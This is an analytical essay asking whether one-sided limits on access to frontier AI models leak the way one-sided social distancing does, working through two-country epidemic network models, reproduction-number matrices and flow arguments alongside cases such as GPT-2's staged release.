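# Do one-sided limits on AI access leak the way one-sided social distancing does?

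## The question and the terms it needs

Social distancing in one country can lose most or all of its benefit if that country keeps even a few contacts with a country that does not distance. Gutin, Hirano and colleagues (2021) found this in *The effect of social distancing on the reach of an epidemic* by simulating an outbreak in two linked populations. A similar worry applies to limits on access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A company may hold back its most capable model, or a government may restrict who can use the models built on its territory, while others set no such limits. If people can get the same capability elsewhere, the restriction may achieve very little.

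No published work appears to connect research on epidemics with research on limiting AI access, so this comparison is new and only as strong as the arguments for it. In *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease*, Danon, Ford and colleagues (2011) noted that the spread of ideas or panic can be modelled much like infection, but they limited their review to disease because how ideas and panic are transmitted is far less clear. Access to an AI model is arguably even less like infection than panic is, because nobody catches it from a neighbour and whoever runs the model can ration it. But a rival can copy the capability or build it independently, and the first developer's rationing does not bind the rival's customers.

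### Contact networks and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists use contact networks, which are graphs in which each point is a person and each link joins two people who can infect each other. An ideal network, as Danon and colleagues describe it, would record the strength of every route of transmission between every pair of people at every moment. Real data usually cover only part of a population and one kind of contact, and often record only whether a contact took place. Modellers therefore often generate artificial networks with known properties. The 2021 result comes from such networks, with a thousand people per country and about ten links per person. A boundary link joins a member of a group that restricts contact to a member of a group that does not.

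The disease then spreads over the network according to the susceptible–infected–removed model, which goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. Susceptible people have not had the disease. Infected people have it and can pass it on. Removed people have had it and can no longer transmit it, because they are immune, isolated or dead. Each day an infected person meets some neighbours, and each susceptible one they meet catches the disease with a fixed probability. Social distancing in this model means a cap on how many neighbours a person meets in a day, not physical distance between people.

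The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. In the figures that Gutin and colleagues used for COVID-19, an infected person meets 10 others a day, infects each with probability 0.03, and stays infectious for 10 days on average. That makes 0.3 new cases a day and 3 over the whole illness, so R is 3, and one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If everyone is limited to two meetings a day, R falls to 0.6, and a hundred cases lead to 60, then 36. A limit of five meetings gives an R of 1.5, which slows the outbreak without stopping it.

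This arithmetic is rough (it ignores, for instance, that an infected person keeps meeting the same neighbours, some of whom already have the disease), but it agrees with the simulations. A cap of two, held for 50 days, eradicated the disease in about 70 per cent of trials, while a cap of five did so in little more than 10 per cent at best. Where the disease survived a cap of two, it could start growing again once the cap was lifted. The 3 is also uncertain. The modellers took it from an earlier estimate and derived the infection probability of 0.03 from it. A footnote to the preprint, *The Effect of Social Distancing on the Reach of an Epidemic* (Gutin, Hirano and colleagues, 2020), cites a best estimate of 2.5 from the US Centers for Disease Control, with a possible range from 2 to 4.

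R depends on the shape of the network as well as on the disease. For a random network, *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* gives a formula in which R is proportional to

(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

where k is the number of links a person has and the angle brackets mean an average over everybody. If all people have exactly ten links, the ratio is (100 − 10) / 10 = 9. If half of them have two links and half have eighteen, the average is still ten, but the average of the squares rises to 164 and the ratio to 15.4. R is then about 70 per cent higher for the same disease and the same average amount of contact, because well-connected people are both likelier to catch the disease and able to give it to more others. Uneven contacts also blur the threshold. The glossary in *Network epidemiology and plant trade networks* restricts the rule that 1 divides growth from decline to homogeneous populations.

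### How developers limit access to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can stop being one within months. Policy concentrates on frontier models because new dangers tend to appear in them first. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, assesses only risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do.

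Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. They can keep it on their own computers and let users send it requests through an interface, the API. They can then refuse a customer, watch for misuse and later withdraw the service. Or they can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the open-weights model, run it and change it, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the 2026 safety report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weights models.

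Staged deployment means releasing a model first to a limited set of users and widening access later. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Over those nine months it studied misuse and gave four research organisations early access to the versions it was holding back.

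By August, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2 model, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version over five times as large as the withheld model. Solaiman and colleagues report that one student who rebuilt the model decided against publishing it after talking to researchers, while a group of students published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. But OpenAI was not the only developer restricting access, so GPT-2 is an imperfect example of a one-sided limit. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their larger models, and in August nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. That changed in the autumn, and when OpenAI published its largest version, it acknowledged that others had already released larger models.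 It said it was completing its original schedule to provide a test case of staged release.

GPT-2 was an unusual staged deployment because OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, and anybody could download each one as it came out. In more recent staged deployments, developers start with a limited group of users and widen access later. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the company opened its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, through the API and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI limited access at the request of the US government, which it had told about the partners' participation. O'Brien (2026) makes a stronger claim in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reporting that only customers approved by the administration could use the strongest model. The restricted stage lasted thirteen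 days, until the general release on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

A stage can also end before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after twelve days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### One developer or one country

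Two situations resemble the country that distances alone, and they need separate treatment. In the first, one developer restricts access while others do not. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In the second, one country restricts access while others do not. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying.

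A developer and a government differ in how much authority they have over the alternative supply. A developer has no authority over its competitors, so a customer it turns away may only need to open an account with another firm. A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, which closes off the nearest substitutes, but it has much less control over foreign developers and model weights that are already public.

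Countries and developers also differ in who bears the harm. A country that imposes social distancing is trying to protect its own residents, and a country that restricts AI access can be described the same way. A developer's employees are not the people mainly at risk, so when a developer restricts access, the protected group has to be the people the restriction is meant to keep safe. That group is usually the general public, including customers of firms that restrict nothing.

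### What "undone" could mean

To say that outsiders have undone a restriction could mean that more people get the capability than the restricting party intended, that more harm reaches the group the restriction protects, or that the same harm arrives, only later. In an epidemic the first two nearly coincide, because each additional infection harms somebody. In AI they can differ widely, because a person with access to a dangerous capability may have no wish to use it or may lack the skill. RUSI makes this point about cyberattacks, where the software built around a model and the operator's competence matter a great deal. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a commercially available model and custom tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. In that case, the number of people with access would have been a poor guide to the damage.

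The answer for GPT-2 differs under each meaning. In the first sense, outsiders at least partly undid the restriction, since several groups rebuilt the model. In the second sense, there was little to undo, because OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, though it admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Delay is measured by the lag, the time between a capability appearing in a restricted model and appearing in one without comparable restrictions. Public models overtook the full-size GPT-2 between August and November, so the lag was between six and nine months.

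In the epidemic model, limits can also delay an outbreak without preventing it, even when there is no second country. When Gutin and colleagues capped daily meetings at five in a single random network, the peak came later, but the disease still reached 79 per cent of people on average, compared with 87 per cent with no cap.

### The leakage rate

Comparing cases as different as these requires a common measure. Let A be the party that restricts, and let H be the harm that reaches the people A is trying to protect, over some fixed period. H takes one value when nobody restricts, another when only A restricts, and a third when all parties do. The leakage rate is the share of the benefit of universal restriction that is lost when A acts alone:

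Leakage = [H(only A) − H(all)] / [H(nobody) − H(all)]

The measure was created for this comparison rather than taken from the epidemic literature or the writing on AI policy. Nobody has yet estimated it for a real restriction on AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack would strike country A 100 times in a year if no country restricted the models that make it easy, 20 times if every country did, and 60 times if only A did. A's restriction alone would prevent 40 of the 80 attacks that a universal restriction would prevent, so the leakage rate is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. The rate would be 1 if A's restriction changed nothing and 0 if it worked as well as a universal one.

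The leakage rate can depend heavily on the period chosen. The 60 attacks might have occurred because a foreign developer matched the restricted models halfway through the year, with 10 attacks in the first six months, at the low rate, and 50 in the second six, at the high one. If nothing changes in the following year, the two-year totals are 200 attacks with no restriction, 160 with A's alone and 40 with everyone's, and the leakage rate is 0.75. Over a decade it would be 0.95. A restriction that only delays access therefore looks fairly good over a short period but nearly worthless over a long one, so any leakage rate should be reported with its period.

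The rate can also exceed 1 if A ends up worse off restricting alone than not restricting at all. This is conceivable for AI because restrictions also shut out people who would have used the model for defence. OpenAI raised this concern when it objected to government-controlled access becoming the norm. The rate is useless when universal restriction would have prevented hardly any harm, because the denominator is then close to zero. This may well have been true of GPT-2, however many groups rebuilt it.

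## How open borders undo distancing in a two-country epidemic model

Gutin and colleagues first simulated an epidemic in one country, then used the same settings for two. Each country has 1,000 people, about ten of whom are infected at the start, and an infected person has a 0.1 chance each day of ceasing to be infectious. The cap on daily meetings, N, lasts 50 days, whatever state the outbreak is in.

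### One country on its own

The modellers ran the one-country epidemic on three kinds of network with the same average number of links per person. In a random network, every pair of people has a 1 per cent chance of being linked. A small-world network starts as a ring in which each person is linked to the five nearest people on either side, and each link then has a one-in-ten chance of moving to somebody else. Most links stay local, but a few cross the ring. A scale-free network grows one person at a time. Each newcomer links to five people already there, favouring those with many links, so a few people become hubs with far more links than everyone else.

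The table gives the share of the population that had caught the disease by the end of a simulation, averaged over 1,000 simulations for each setting. The figures come from Gutin and colleagues.

| Daily cap (N) | Random | Small-world | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 87.1% | 82.9% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 81.5% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 59.8% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 70.1% | 46.3% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 29.7% | 43.3% |
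| 2 | 25.8% | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 10.4% |

The averages for strict caps are misleading because hardly any single trial came close to them. With a cap of two in the random network, 28 per cent of trials ended in herd immunity, with too few susceptible people left for new cases to multiply. In nearly all the others, the disease died out early. The average of 25.8 per cent infected would fit about 85 per cent of people catching the disease in the trials that reached herd immunity and 2 or 3 per cent in those where it died out early. A cap of two therefore usually stops the disease almost completely, but when it fails, the country has nearly the whole epidemic.

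In the scale-free column, a cap of ten oddly led to fewer infections than a cap of five. It also had a lower average peak, with 13 per cent of the population infected at once against 19 per cent. Gutin and colleagues attribute this to the hubs. Under a cap of ten, hubs tend to catch the disease during the 50 days, when they can pass it to only ten people a day, and they are immune by the time the cap ends. Under a cap of five, more hubs escape infection until the restrictions end, and then they spread the disease to everybody they know.

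### Adding a country that does not distance

For the two-country test, the modellers gave country A a neighbour, B, with the same population, type of network and share of people infected at the start. They linked each possible pair of people from different countries with probability 1/(10n), where n is the population of one country. With n at 1,000, each of the million pairs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being linked, which gives about 100 boundary links, compared with about 5,000 links inside each country. Residents of A had an average of 0.1 foreign contacts each. A then imposed its cap for 50 days while B did nothing.

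Gutin and colleagues found that distancing worked less well in A than in the isolated country, even with a cap of two, because new cases kept arriving from B. They describe the extra tenth of a contact per person as seemingly negligible, and they conclude that countries need to coordinate their policies.

The border in this model is more open than it may sound. The cap limits how many neighbours an infected person visits, but not how many visits a susceptible person receives. Infected people in B have no cap, so they visit all their contacts every day, including any friend in A, whose own cap gives no protection. In reality, someone who sees only two people a day would be harder for a foreign friend to meet.

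### How much disease a hundred links carry

The modellers do not say how many cases crossed the border, but their settings allow a rough calculation for the random network. About 870 of B's 1,000 residents eventually catch the disease, and each has 0.1 links to A on average. To find the chance p that an infected person passes the disease along one particular link, note that this can happen today, with probability 0.03. Otherwise, with probability 0.97 × 0.9, the person is still infectious tomorrow and has not yet infected that neighbour, and the situation repeats. So

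p = 0.03 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.9) ≈ 0.236

and the number of imported cases is about

870 × 0.1 × 0.236 ≈ 20.

With a cap of two, A's R is about 0.6. One imported case leads to 0.6 further cases, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases including the first. Twenty imports therefore account for about 50 cases, and the ten people in A infected at the start account for another 25.

Suppose for now that A keeps its cap until B's epidemic is over. About 75 of A's residents catch the disease, compared with 870 if neither country distances and 25 if both do. The leakage rate is (75 − 25) / (870 − 25), or about 0.06. B's refusal to distance triples A's cases, but A still gets about 94 per cent of the benefit it would have if both countries distanced. The leak would be smaller if the cap also limited the visits that people in A receive. A resident with ten contacts and a cap of two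 would see a foreign friend on about one day in five, and the 20 imports would fall to about 5.

The result depends on how far A has pushed R below 1. At a cap of three, R is about 0.9 and each import leads to as many as ten cases, so the same calculation gives a leakage rate of about 0.26. This is probably too high, because it ignores people who are already immune. At a cap of five, R is 1.5 and A's outbreak grows even without imports from B. Imports then make little difference, because the cap had little benefit for them to undo.

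In *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures*, Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025) showed that a community can protect itself in this way with its borders open. They analysed two communities with travel between them and an epidemic that starts in the first. Once a noticeable share of the first community has caught the disease, the second cuts its own transmission enough to bring R below 1, and travel continues. They proved that the share of the second community that ever catches the disease then tends to zero as the populations grow. Travellers keep bringing infections in, but each one leads to only a limited number of further cases. In simulations with ten million people in each community, a fivefold cut in transmission was enough to prevent a noticeable outbreak in the second.

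Their formula for R also provides a check on the figures above. For a random network it is

R = cβ / (β + γ)

where c is the average number of links, β the rate at which an infected person infects a given neighbour, and γ the rate of recovery. With 10, 0.03 and 0.1 this comes to 2.3, not the 3 that Gutin and colleagues aimed for, because nobody can infect the same neighbour twice. An R of 3 would imply that 94 per cent of an unrestricted population catches the disease. An R of 2.3 implies 86 per cent, which is very close to the 87 per cent in the simulations. At a cap of two the correction is small, from 0.6 to about 0.57, so the import calculation barely changes.

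### What happens when the cap ends

Borgs and colleagues assume the second community never relaxes its measures. In the 2021 model, A stops its measures on day 50, and the boundary links cause harm after that.

Under a cap of two, an infected person causes about 0.06 new cases a day and has a 0.1 chance of recovering each day, so the number of infected people shrinks by about 4 per cent a day. If A were alone, its ten initial cases would dwindle to 10 × 0.96⁵⁰, or about 1.3, by the time the cap ended. That fits the simulations, in which the disease had often, but not always, disappeared by then. Imported cases have less time to die out because they arrive later. If the 20 imports arrive on about day 30 on average, 20 × 0.96²⁰ gives roughly 9 more infected people in A on day 50. This is an approximation, and a few of the 20 would arrive after the cap had ended.

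So A returns to normal life with around ten infected people instead of one, and with more than nine-tenths of its population still susceptible. An equation in Borgs and colleagues' paper gives a single infected person in an unrestricted network with these settings about a 60 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak. With ten such people, an outbreak is almost certain. A then has the epidemic that it avoided for 50 days, and the leakage rate over the whole period is close to 1.

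The same country with the same hundred links can therefore have a leakage rate of 0.06 or nearly 1, depending on when it stops distancing. If A kept distancing until B's wave had passed and A's own last cases had cleared, few infected people would be left in B to travel to A. But nearly everybody in A would still be susceptible, so a single infected visitor from a third country could start an outbreak.

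### How good the evidence is

This account of the mechanism rests on arithmetic, and the published two-country simulations are too few to confirm it. The published two-country graphs come from one trial for each cap and network type, while the one-country results come from 1,000 trials. *COVID-19_network*, Toda's archive of code and data for the simulations, lists saved results from 1,000 replications for each of the three one-country networks, but only a separate script and a single results file for the two-country model.

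A single trial is weak evidence when outcomes vary so much. A cap of two fails in about 30 per cent of trials even without a second country, so a run in which the disease returns to A could have ended the same way without B. In the small-world network, the disease also survived a cap of two in the paper's illustrative one-country run, so distancing had already failed there without open borders.

The paper's abstract warns that the benefits of distancing "may be completely undone" by outside connections, while its discussion of the two-country graphs makes the weaker claim that distancing is less effective. The paper raises complete undoing as a possibility but does not measure an average loss. The calculation above suggests that this average would depend heavily on how long the policy lasted.

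*Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that the effect is real, because it averages its two-country results over 10,000 runs. Each country locks down when the number of critically ill people passes a threshold, and reopens once the number has stayed below the threshold for a set period, rather than on a fixed date. One country waits for 12 critical cases, then cuts daily contacts per person from 15 to 1.25. The other acts at 3 critical cases but still allows 6 contacts a day. The two policies are about equally likely to overwhelm the hospitals during a country's first wave.

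The harsh country did very well next to a neighbour with the same policy, but it suffered repeated outbreaks next to the gentle one. The gentle country's epidemic lasted much longer and kept sending infections across the border, most of which set off a new wave and forced another lockdown. The effect was visible when only 1 in 10,000 contacts crossed the border and disappeared below 1 in 100,000. The share is about 1 in 100 in Gutin and colleagues' smaller model. But Svoboda and colleagues gave their country 20,000 people, so even 1 in 10,000 amounts to about 30 cross-border contacts a day in normal times, not so far from the hundred links in the smaller model.

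In their results, the benefit can also disappear in another way. A harsh country that locks down again whenever cases rise can avoid the full epidemic, but it goes through more lockdowns and has more critical cases. A model with a single 50-day policy cannot represent this outcome.

A model with more realistic geography suggests that the leak can be very uneven. *A spatio-temporal hybrid approach for mathematical epidemiological metapopulation models* (2026) divides Germany into four regions and uses data on daily trips between 400 counties to move people among them. When one region had no measures and the other three kept theirs, the unrestricted region had about the same wave as it would have with no measures anywhere. Infections rose only slightly in the north-west and the east, but the middle-west had a relatively large number despite its restrictions.

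### Strict rules and immunity

The more successful A's distancing is, the fewer of its people become immune, and the worse the outbreak can be when the disease returns. In the one-country simulations where control failed and the trial ended in herd immunity, the average peak was higher under stricter caps. In the random network, it rose from 21.1 per cent of the population infected at once under a cap of five to 24.7 per cent under a cap of two and 25.1 per cent under a cap of one. In the scale-free network, it rose more steeply, from 20.4 per cent under a cap of five to 27.1 per cent under a cap of one.

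Strict caps are no worse than doing nothing. In the random network, the peak with no cap was 26.6 per cent, slightly above the peak after a failed cap of one, and strict caps seldom fail when the country is isolated. Over all trials, the average peak under a cap of two was 7.7 per cent. Boundary links make failure much more likely, so they do the most harm to the policy that would otherwise have worked best.

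In Svoboda and colleagues' model, open borders give each country a reason to be less strict. Under the gentle policy, enough people become immune in the first wave that later waves are small and end quickly, whatever the neighbour does. The harsh policy leaves almost nobody immune, so each new wave can be as large as the last. Unless its border is nearly closed, a government that mainly wants to avoid overwhelming its hospitals does better with the gentle policy, whichever policy its neighbour chooses. But when both governments choose the gentle policy, each country has about ten times as many critical cases as it would if both chose the harsh one. Svoboda and colleagues compare this to a social dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everybody worse off.

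Relaxing the rules in stages might ease the trade-off. Gutin and colleagues tried a cap that started at two and rose by one every ten days until it reached ten, with all limits removed after day 90. They compared this with a constant cap of ten for 50 days. Gradual relaxation gave better results in the random and small-world networks but worse ones in the scale-free network, where the constant cap again let hubs become immune while they could infect few others. These were also single trials, and the two policies differ in length and severity as well as in whether they change over time, so the comparison is weak evidence about gradual relaxation itself.

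### Exempting some of the population

The unrestricted group can also be within the same country. In another test, the modellers randomly chose 10 per cent of the population as essential workers, allowed them ten contacts a day, and capped everyone else at two or five. They ran one trial for each combination of network type and cap.

Their interpretation of the results is hard to follow. They report only a minor difference from the runs without essential workers, which would suggest that exemptions are fairly harmless. But they also conclude that distancing would do little unless the rules for everyone else were extremely strict.

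If nine-tenths of people are capped at two contacts a day and the exempt tenth at ten, an infected person meets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 people a day on average. The exemptions raise R from 0.6 to 0.84, so the outbreak still shrinks, but by less than 2 per cent a day instead of 4. Ten initial cases would leave four or five infected people on day 50, compared with one or two without exemptions. The two outbreaks might look similar during the policy but have quite different chances of returning after it ends. With a cap of five, the exemptions raise R from 1.5 to 1.65, so the outbreak grows with or without them.

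By the same arithmetic, R reaches 1 when about a sixth of the population is exempt from a cap of two. Gutin and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of jobs in the United States are essential. Not everybody has a job, and not every essential worker meets ten people a day, but a country could plausibly exempt enough of its own residents to bring R to 1 despite a strict cap, even without any foreign contacts.

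### Closing the links instead

If boundary links sustain the disease in A, an obvious response is to cut them. Another team of modellers tested this in 2021 on artificial networks and one built from mobile-phone location data, each made up of many communities. They started the outbreak in one community and reduced contact between communities by varying amounts, with no distancing inside them.

In the model, cutting 90 per cent of the contact between communities delayed the peak and lowered it from 74 per cent of the population infected at once to 56 per cent, but everybody still caught the disease eventually. Closing the boundaries worked clearly better than spreading the same reduction over all contacts only when it removed more than 90 per cent of the contact between communities. Distancing by everybody was far more effective. Cutting all contacts to 30 per cent of their normal level stopped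 the epidemic without any closures.

The simulated disease was extremely contagious, infecting the entire population when nothing held it back, and a partial closure might do more against a less contagious one. The simulations also differ from the two-country model, in which A distances but leaves its border open. The simulated communities restrict their borders but carry on as normal inside, so a single infection that gets through is enough to start a full outbreak, and letting in two infections instead of twenty makes little difference.

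The number of imported cases matters much more for a country that is already distancing. If A cut 90 per cent of its hundred boundary links and kept its cap of two, the rough calculation would give 2 imported cases instead of 20, and about one extra infected person in A on day 50 instead of nine. In the community simulations, too, closures helped noticeably more when people also reduced their contacts within each community. Countries in real epidemics rarely combined the two measures so neatly, so these results don't show what their partly closed borders achieved.

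## Why a few links between groups can be enough

Only about 1 per cent of the links in the two-country model, a hundred in all, are between the two countries. How much they matter depends mostly on how fast the disease spreads inside each country, and a table of four numbers shows why.

### Reproduction numbers for two groups

A single R cannot describe two countries, because a case in A can cause new cases in A, in B or in both. Epidemiologists use a matrix instead. Each column shows how many new cases one existing case causes on average, and each row shows where they occur:

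| | One case in A causes | One case in B causes |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in A | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| New cases in B | 0.02 | 3 |

The 0.6 is A's own reproduction number under a cap of two meetings a day, and the 3 is B's with no cap. The small numbers are for infections across the border, calculated by multiplying 0.1 foreign contacts per person by the chance of infecting each one, about 0.24. The number for infections from A to B should be even lower, because the cap also limits visits abroad, but this has almost no effect on the result.

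Suppose A has 1 case and B has 120. The next generation, meaning the cases that these cause directly, has 0.6 × 1 + 0.02 × 120 = 3 cases in A and about 360 in B. Both numbers have tripled. Outbreaks that start from a different mix soon settle near this ratio of 1 to 120, and from then on cases triple in both countries every generation. This settled growth factor is the matrix's leading eigenvalue. For a matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b and c off it, the formula is

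λ = ½ [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

Neither b nor c can be negative, so the square root is at least as large as the difference between a and d. λ is therefore at least as large as the larger of a and d. In the example it is 3.0002, barely above B's own R of 3. A's distancing cannot stop the combined outbreak from growing, however strict it is, and A's cases keep growing at B's pace even though A's own R is well below 1.

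The combined outbreak can grow without causing a large epidemic in A, which has less than 1 per cent as many cases as B. The eigenvalue also applies only while nearly everybody is still susceptible. Once B runs out of people to infect, growth stops in both countries.

The method extends to any number of groups. *A minimal model for multigroup adaptive SIS epidemics* (Achterberg, Sensi and Sottile, 2024) calculates R for a network of communities as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix like this one. In the model, people drop contacts as infections rise and resume them as infections fall. These reactions do not change R if people keep all their normal contacts when there is no disease, because R describes the first few cases, before anybody has reacted. A community that distances only after it sees infections can therefore make an outbreak smaller but cannot prevent one from starting.

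### How many cases one import causes

With A's R at 0.6, each import led to 2.5 cases in total. The same reasoning works for any R below 1. If T is the average total, including the import itself, then T = 1 + R × T, because each of the R new cases starts a similar chain, and so

T = 1 / (1 − R)

This factor is 1.4 when R is 0.3, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect. For example, lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents as many cases as halving the number of imports.

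These are averages, and individual chains vary widely. With an R of 0.6, more than half of all imports infect nobody, while a few start chains of ten or more.

In simulations by Nande, Adlam and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, the total number of infections rose steeply as R approached and passed 1. They modelled a city of a million people with an R of about 3 before any measures. When measures cut transmission by 90 per cent (an R of 0.3), about 0.65 per cent of the population caught the disease over the whole epidemic, hardly more than the 0.6 per cent under perfect isolation. The total was 3 per cent with a 70 per cent cut (an R of 0.9) and 58 per cent with a 50 per cent cut (an R of 1.5). The chains of infection in this city began with people who were already infected when the measures started, but a chain that begins with an imported case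 grows or dies out in the same way.

### Two groups that are both contained

Two countries can also keep an outbreak going together when neither could do so alone. Suppose both have an R of 0.6, and each case causes c new cases across the border. One case in A leads to 2.5 cases there in total, and these cause 2.5c cases in B. Each of those leads to 2.5 cases in B, which cause new infections in A in the same way. The outbreak grows only if each infection that crosses the border leads to more than one new infection back across it, so 2.5c must be above 1, which means c must be above 0.4. The eigenvalue formula gives the same answer, since λ is 0.6 + c when the two countries are identical.

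A cross-border term of 0.4 is a substantial connection, since each case would have to cause two-thirds as many infections abroad as at home. With the 0.02 from the two-country model, the combined growth factor is only 0.62, so a hundred links pose little risk to two countries that both distance strictly.

But much weaker connections are enough if both countries are only just under control. In general, two groups that are each below 1 sustain an outbreak together when

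b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

If two countries each have a domestic R of 0.95, a cross-border term of just over 0.05 is enough to make the outbreak grow. Each country might then see its outbreak shrink when the border is closed and grow when it is open.

### Cuts and flows

A cut is a set of links whose removal separates two parts of a network. The hundred boundary links are a cut between A and B. Cuts have a precise role in problems where something flows, such as water through pipes. Suppose a reservoir supplies a town through three pumping stations called East, West and Border, and every pipe carries water in one direction only:

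| Pipe | Capacity (units a day) |
|---|---|
| Reservoir to East | 8 |
| Reservoir to West | 6 |
| East to Border | 3 |
| West to Border | 2 |
| Border to Town | 10 |

The town can receive at most 5 units of water a day, because all its water has to pass through the two pipes that lead into Border, which together carry at most 5. These two pipes are the smallest cut, meaning the set of pipes with the least total capacity whose removal would cut the town off. For comparison, the two pipes leaving the reservoir can carry 14 units a day, and the last pipe into the town can carry 10.

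The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, guarantees that the town can receive the full 5. If it is receiving less, more water can be sent, though some of the existing flow may have to be rerouted. When no more can be sent, full pipes separate the places that extra water could still reach from the rest, and these pipes form the smallest cut. Enlarging any of the other three pipes would bring the town no extra water, while halving the capacity into Border would halve the town's supply.

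### Flowing and copying

If the pipes into Border lose 90 per cent of their capacity, the town gets 50 units of water over a hundred days instead of 500, because water does not multiply after it arrives. A disease that reaches an unrestricted town can grow from one case to thousands without any further imports. If cases triple in each generation of the disease, reducing imports by 90 per cent delays the epidemic by little more than two generations. Its eventual size depends on the town's population and R, and hardly at all on the capacity of the links into the town.

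The capacity of the links between groups limits how much of a fixed quantity, such as water, can get across, but it mainly delays something that copies itself, such as a disease. A developer's rationed supply of answers from an AI model is more like the water, and a model that others can copy is more like the disease.

But even a disease behaves like a flow when the group it enters has an R below 1, so halving the imported cases halves the harm. This is why the same hundred links caused so little harm in A during distancing and so much afterwards.

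Cutting links can also keep a disease out of A entirely if B's outbreak ends before any infection takes hold there. Suppose A has no cases of its own and no restrictions, and B's outbreak would send it about 20 cases, each with a 60 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak. A is then almost certain to have an epidemic. Removing 90 per cent of the boundary links reduces the expected number of imported cases to 2 and gives A about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding an epidemic. Removing 99 per cent raises that chance to nearly 90 per cent.

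These odds depend on the number of imported cases, not on the share of links that stay open. If each country had ten million people instead of a thousand, with the same number of contacts per person, B would send about 200,000 cases to A. Closing 99 per cent of the links would still let in 2,000, and A would have almost no chance of avoiding an epidemic.

### What studies of coupled networks found

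*Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks* (Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá, 2012) models a disease on two linked networks. People who recover can catch the disease again, so it can persist indefinitely. The paper shows that the leading eigenvalue of the combined system is always larger than that of either network alone. As with the two contained countries, a disease that would die out in each network separately could persist once they were linked. Simulations with a million people in each network supported the theory, though the threshold differed slightly from the predicted one.

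The simulated disease could persist with few links between the networks, but only if each network was fairly close to its own threshold. Fewer links were needed when they belonged to people who already had many contacts in their own network, so the disease could persist or die out with the same number of links, depending on how they were distributed. Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues had sexual networks in mind, where surveys suggest that the people with the most partners in one network also tend to have the most in the other.

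Dickison, Havlin and Stanley (2012), in *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks*, reached an apparently different conclusion. They used a model in which recovery gives immunity, and linked a sparse network, A, to a denser one, B. When the coupling was strong, an epidemic started in both networks at once. When it was weak, some diseases caused an epidemic in B but only small, isolated clusters of cases in A, which they called a mixed phase. In one of their examples, people had an average of 1.5 links inside A, 6 inside B and 0.1 between the networks. The disease became epidemic in B at an infection probability of about 0.035 a day, but in A only at about 0.043.

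Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues found no sign of a mixed phase, because in their model a disease that persists in one network is always present in the other. This finding can be reconciled with that of Dickison and colleagues. In Dickison and colleagues' example, with an infection probability of 0.04, an epidemic in B would infect about 1,900 of its 10,000 people. They would pass about 35 cases to A, where each would lead to 1.4 cases on average, for a total of about 50. The disease would be present in A, as Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues said, but it would infect only half a per cent of A's population, in small clusters rather than an epidemic, which is what Dickison and colleagues meant by a mixed phase.

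During its 50 days of distancing, country A is in much the same position. According to Dickison and colleagues, the epidemic in the better-connected city of a weakly coupled pair depends largely on that city's own conditions, while every case that persists in the less connected city ultimately comes from its neighbour. They also found that two networks with the same average number of internal links are always strongly coupled, however few links join them. Two countries with identical policies therefore have the same threshold, and the border between them affects only how soon the disease crosses.

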